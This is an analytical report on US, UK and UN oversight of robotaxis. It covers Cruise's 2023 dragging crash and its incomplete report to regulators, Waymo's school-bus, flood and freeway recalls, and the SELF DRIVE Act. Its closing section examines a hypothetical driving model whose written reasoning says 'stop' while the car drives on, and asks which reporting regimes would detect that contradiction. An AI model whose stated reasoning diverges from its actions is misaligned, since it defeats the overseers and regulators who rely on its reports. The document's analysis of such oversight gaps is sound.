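A recall does not necessarily take cars off the road. Federal law requires a manufacturer that finds a safety defect to notify NHTSA within five working days and to fix the defect free of charge. The owner of an ordinary car gets a letter and may visit a dealer. A robotaxi company usually owns every affected vehicle, so it sends new software to its own fleet and has no other owners to notify.

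A company often fixes a fault in its driverless fleet before it issues a recall. Waymo's cars had been hitting gates and chains across roadways, and by December 26, 2024, the company had installed software across its fleet that made such collisions much less likely. The recall came four months later and made no further changes to the cars. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) records that Waymo's Safety Board decided on May 1, 2025, to conduct the recall to meet the company's reporting obligations.

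The recall report was still useful because it committed the company to a public description of the defect and the remedy. If NHTSA suspects that the remedy has not worked, it can open a "recall query". It can also open an investigation on its own, usually with a preliminary evaluation followed by a more detailed engineering analysis, and it can order a recall if the company refuses to conduct one.

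### What companies have to report

NHTSA gets much of its information about crashes from its 2021 Standing General Order, which requires companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system or driver assistance system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Companies originally had to report the most serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or injure a pedestrian, within a day. NHTSA extended the deadline to five days in 2025. Companies report many of the less serious crashes monthly.

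Regulators can open an investigation within days of a crash. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo in Santa Monica, California, hit a girl who had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near her elementary school. She had minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation within six days, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). Waymo responded that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6, and that an attentive human driver, according to its model, would have hit her at about 14. That comparison assumes the human would have been driving at the speed the car chose, but NHTSA is also examining whether the car should have been more cautious near a school at drop-off time.

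If the car had missed the girl by a meter, the order would not have required a report. The order also relies on companies to describe their crashes fully.

### Cruise and the second movement

Cruise's robotaxis had the state permits that California requires in addition to federal certification. In August 2023, the state allowed the company to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On the evening of October 2, a human driver in the city hit a woman who was crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her at about 19 mph and stopped. It then pulled toward the side of the road, reaching almost 8 mph, and dragged her about 20 feet.

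Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise, found that the software had misclassified it as a side impact and had not correctly located the woman afterward. The software was designed to move the car out of traffic after some collisions, which is often a sensible way to reach a minimal risk condition. When Cruise recalled 950 vehicles that November, it described the defect as pulling over when the car should have stayed still. On this account, the car moved because its software misclassified the crash, and nothing public suggests that it had produced text saying it would stay where it was.

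Cruise's account of a terrible crash to regulators led to the end of its service. Its staff met with several agencies the next day. According to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, they meant to show the full video without describing it, but connection problems disrupted the video in some meetings and nobody mentioned the dragging. More than 100 employees already knew about it. The written crash report to NHTSA also left it out. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude toward regulators, and did not find that staff had set out to deceive them. That reading is hard to reconcile with Cruise's later admission, in a criminal case, that it intended the false report to influence the investigation.

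On October 24, the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that its vehicles were unsafe and that it had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide within days. Its penalties eventually came to about $2.1 million: $112,500 to the state's utilities regulator, $1.5 million to NHTSA, and the $500,000 in the criminal case. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise when it stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, so losing the permits and public trust mattered far more than the fines.

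Britain's offences of falsifying or withholding safety information, which are not yet in force, closely fit this conduct. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or 14 if the information concerned a danger that later killed or seriously injured someone. But the offences have a limit when a driving model writes out its reasons. A company that has never compared those reasons with its cars' trajectories does not know how often the two contradict each other, so it cannot withhold that rate.

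### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off. In August 2025, Waymo released software that predicted other road users' behavior in a new way. According to its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the new predictions interfered with an older feature that moves the car out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A car waiting for a school bus sometimes computed that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the stop arm was still out.

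Waymo wrote that the system "reasoned that it should proceed". This is an engineer's description of a computation, and the filing mentions no written trace of its reasoning. If Waymo is right about the cause, the cars' actions matched the software's decision, but that decision was wrong.

Waymo's own monitoring found the first known event on September 22. The Standing General Order did not apply because nobody had crashed, and NHTSA instead learned of the problem from a media report about one incident, which led it to open an investigation on October 17 (NHTSA, *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). NHTSA (2025) thought earlier incidents were highly likely, since the fleet was covering about two million miles a week. Austin's school district was collecting video from cameras on its buses and had documented 19 violations by late November.

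Waymo decided on October 30 to release a fix outside its usual schedule, and installed it on all affected cars between November 5 and 17. On December 2, its Safety Board decided to recall the software on 3,067 vehicles, after reviewing how often human drivers pass school buses. By then, the company had linked 12 citations to the defect.

The school district had also asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while students were traveling. On November 24, Tanya Topka, an NHTSA official, asked the company whether it would do so (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

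The violations continued after the fix. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* describes a video from December 19 in which a Waymo slows but does not fully stop as an adult and a child cross in front of it to reach their bus. Blad reported that Austin's count had reached 23 violations by late January, and that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. On January 23, the NTSB opened its own investigation, which it expected to take 12 to 14 months.

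In the January 12 incident, one of those under investigation, a remote assistant gave the car a wrong answer. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did. Waymo had fixed a different cause, and a better rule about priority vehicles would not have helped, because the person who was supposed to resolve the car's uncertainty made the mistake.

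Waymo says its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers are, and notes that Austin had recorded more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers. But human drivers also meet far more school buses, so a fair comparison would use violations per encounter. Waymo says its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week. If they do so 3,000 times a week, the 12 citations in the seven weeks before the fix come to about one per 1,750 encounters, although some violations surely went uncited. By the 3/n rule used earlier for crosswalks, about 5,250 encounters without a violation would show with 95 percent confidence that the new rate was lower, and the fleet would have that many in less than two weeks. A company that checked every encounter instead of waiting for citations could therefore learn quickly whether a fix had worked.

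On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). That is surprising because Austin's count rose only from 19 to 23 between late November and late January. NHTSA may be counting later incidents and those in other cities.

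Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but schools were closed for much of the summer, and a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or an officer records it and somebody then pursues it.

Requiring approval before use might not have prevented this, because the behavior appeared in an update to a service that had been running for years. A European authority has to review changes that significantly affect an approved system, and its review could have caught the error if someone had tested how the new predictions affected a car waiting at a school bus. The review could also have delayed the remedy, which Waymo began installing six days after deciding on it.

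### Waymo and the flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit in San Antonio, Texas. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". The flood swept it into a creek.

This case looks the most like the hypothetical robotaxi that writes "stop" and drives on, although a car can detect a hazard without deciding to stop for it. Waymo describes the defect as slowing without stopping on higher-speed roads, which suggests that the planner chose a slower path and the car followed it. A log showing "stop" as the chosen maneuver would point to a mismatch between decision and action, but Waymo has published no such log, and there is no public evidence that the car wrote any reasons.

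Waymo restricted its service the same day and decided on a recall four days later. The recall covers up to 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed their operational design domain, using weather controls and altered maps to keep them away from fast roads that were likely to flood. This did not change how the vehicles drive, and Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report in May.

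This kind of remedy is quick, but it works only if the company can predict where the water will be. On May 20, a newspaper reporter in Atlanta rode in a Waymo that drove through flooded roads several times before leaving her stranded, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). Another Waymo stalled in water nearly up to its headlights. It is unclear whether those streets were fast enough for the recall's restrictions to apply. Waymo then paused service in Atlanta, Nashville and four Texas cities. It was still relying on pauses in November, when it suspended service in the San Francisco Bay Area during a storm, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026).

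Pausing the service is right if the cars cannot reliably handle a flood. It also makes the service depend on staff noticing a risk that a passenger might assume the car can handle alone.

### When a recall does not hold

Problems with Waymo's freeway service fell under both federal and state powers. In April 2026, six of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On May 18, seven more drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction in the Bay Area. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the defect to cars not recognizing the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo suspended freeway driving, recalled 3,871 vehicles, and had updated all its driverless cars by June 29.

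On November 5, three Waymos drove into a construction zone on U.S. Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. The California DMV banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. The agency noted that the incidents came after corrective actions and despite an earlier restriction, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026).

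Waymo says that the construction-zone encounters caused no collisions or injuries, but the DMV did not need either to impose the ban. The ban lasts until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem. Waymo has also stopped offering freeway rides in its other markets, Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*.

The state therefore puts the burden of proof on the company, whereas in a federal recall query the agency has to investigate whether the remedy was inadequate while the cars keep driving. NHTSA opened its query about school buses almost a year after Waymo had finished installing the fix. The state's method is faster and more cautious, but it can be too cautious. Keeping a car off freeways sends some of its trips onto city streets, which have more pedestrians and intersections.

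### What Congress and NHTSA propose

The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, a bill that Representative Bob Latta introduced in the US House in February, would keep self-certification but also require a manufacturer to have a safety case before selling an automated driving system or putting it into service. In the safety case, the manufacturer would have to explain why the system does not present an unreasonable risk and how it meets a list of competencies. These include responding to pedestrians and reaching a minimal risk condition, as well as responding to school buses and obeying traffic laws, where Waymo's cars fell short.

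Under the bill, the manufacturer would write, judge and keep the safety case. NHTSA would see it on request but would not have to approve it before the cars went into service. The bill would require a safety case for each "ADS version", but it is unclear whether every software release counts as a version. If only major versions count, the release that caused the school bus problem might not have needed a new safety case.

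The bill would also replace the Standing General Order for automated driving systems with a national database, and give companies at least 30 days to report a crash. They would have to report deaths, injuries that require a trip to the hospital, inflated airbags, towed vehicles, and any crash in which a car hits a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. FreightWaves' *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs* (2026) notes that an earlier draft had a shorter deadline and also covered any crash with a police report. Minor collisions would mostly disappear from the data, which would be a loss because patterns in them can reveal a defect before it hurts someone, as they did with Avride. But companies would have to report their mileage every quarter for five years, which would let researchers calculate crash rates for fleets other than Waymo's.

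The most contested part of the bill would override some state rules. A state could not prohibit a manufacturer, "in whole or in part", from selling a system or introducing it into interstate commerce if the manufacturer had developed a safety case. States also could not require their own reports of the crashes in the database. They would keep authority over traffic laws, vehicle registration, insurance and congestion.

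California's freeway ban shows how hard this could be to apply. The DMV could argue that it was regulating where a vehicle may drive, not whether Waymo may introduce it. Waymo could reply that closing the freeways prohibits its service "in part". A statewide suspension like Cruise's would be even more open to that argument, because it would keep the whole service off the road.

Supporters want one set of national rules. Latta argues that there is no federal framework for the technology, and Tesla says the bill would save lives and help American manufacturing, according to Fox News' *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*. Marc Scribner, an analyst at the libertarian Reason Foundation, makes a technical argument for starting with safety cases, though he was writing about the similar requirement for trucks in the BUILD America 250 Act. In Reason's *House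 Transportation Bill Eliminates Obscure Rule That Effectively Bans Driverless Trucks* (2026), he says that nobody yet agrees on the right performance standard or how to test it. Developers could also tune their software to pass a fixed test without making the cars safer.

Scribner is right that no good test is ready, but without an agreed standard it is hard to tell a strong safety case from a weak one. Leveson's warning about confirmation bias matters more when nobody outside the company has to read the safety case. The record so far supports Smith's view that states should keep their power over unsafe drivers. In both the Cruise and the freeway cases, a state agency restricted the cars within weeks, while the federal process took longer or left them driving. A reasonable compromise would be for federal law to set the vehicle requirements and for states to remain free to suspend a fleet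 that keeps breaking their traffic laws.

The bill advanced by 12 votes to 11 in February. Fox News attributes the vote to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, but the small number of votes suggests that one of its subcommittees held it. By June, the committee had passed other vehicle-safety legislation without any major provisions on automated vehicles, and Mondaq doubted that the committee would agree on a broader bill. The bill's deadline for the crash database passed on September 30. If Congress does not enact the bill before its term ends on January 3, 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

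A federal assessment of how well the software drives is further away. In January 2025, NHTSA proposed a voluntary program in which independent assessors would review a company's safety case and safety management. The SELF DRIVE Act would let the agency use safety standards to define the required competencies more precisely, and would give it four years to recommend new standards. An assessment could put every system through the same encounters with pedestrians, school buses and lane closures. It would need enough variations to find failures that happen once in thousands of encounters, and somebody would have to decide when a software update requires a new test.

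### Would anyone notice a mismatch that caused no crash?

Suppose again that the invented robotaxi writes "stop", drives through the crosswalk and misses the pedestrian. What regulators would learn depends on how they get their information:

| Source of information | When regulators would hear of the event | What they would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Standing General Order | Never, because there was no crash | Nothing |
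| California's notices | If an officer saw it | That the car failed to yield |
| UN rules | If the maker's monitoring flagged it | The failure to yield, and the contradiction if the maker checks for one |
| British Act | If a complaint or report led to an investigation | Both, if investigators asked for the text and the trajectory |
| SELF DRIVE Act | If NHTSA requested a safety case that covered such events | Possibly a contradiction rate, but probably not this event |

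The pedestrian might complain, or a bystander's video might reach the news, as happened with the school buses. Either would bring the car's behavior to NHTSA's attention, but not the text the car produced. Investigators would have to know that the car produces text and ask for it.

The contradiction would have been even harder to notice if the crosswalk had been empty and the model had written about a pedestrian who wasn't there. Driving through would then have been correct and legal, so nobody outside the company would have had a reason to look. Yet the same weak connection between the text and the car's motion could matter at the next crosswalk, particularly if the company's safety case relies on the text.

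The UN rules come closest to exposing a contradiction between a vehicle's written reasoning and its trajectory, because they require continuous monitoring and an audit of the company's safety management. An auditor could ask how often the two disagree and whether anyone investigates. But the published accounts of the rules don't mention written reasoning, and a company could satisfy an auditor with statistics about crashes, hard braking and traffic violations.

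The UN framework also excludes driver assistance, according to AFP, so it does not cover cars such as Li Auto's. The first large collections of cases where a car's driving does not match its stated reasoning may therefore come from vehicles outside the new rules. In those vehicles, a human driver may correct some of the mistakes before they become reportable crashes.
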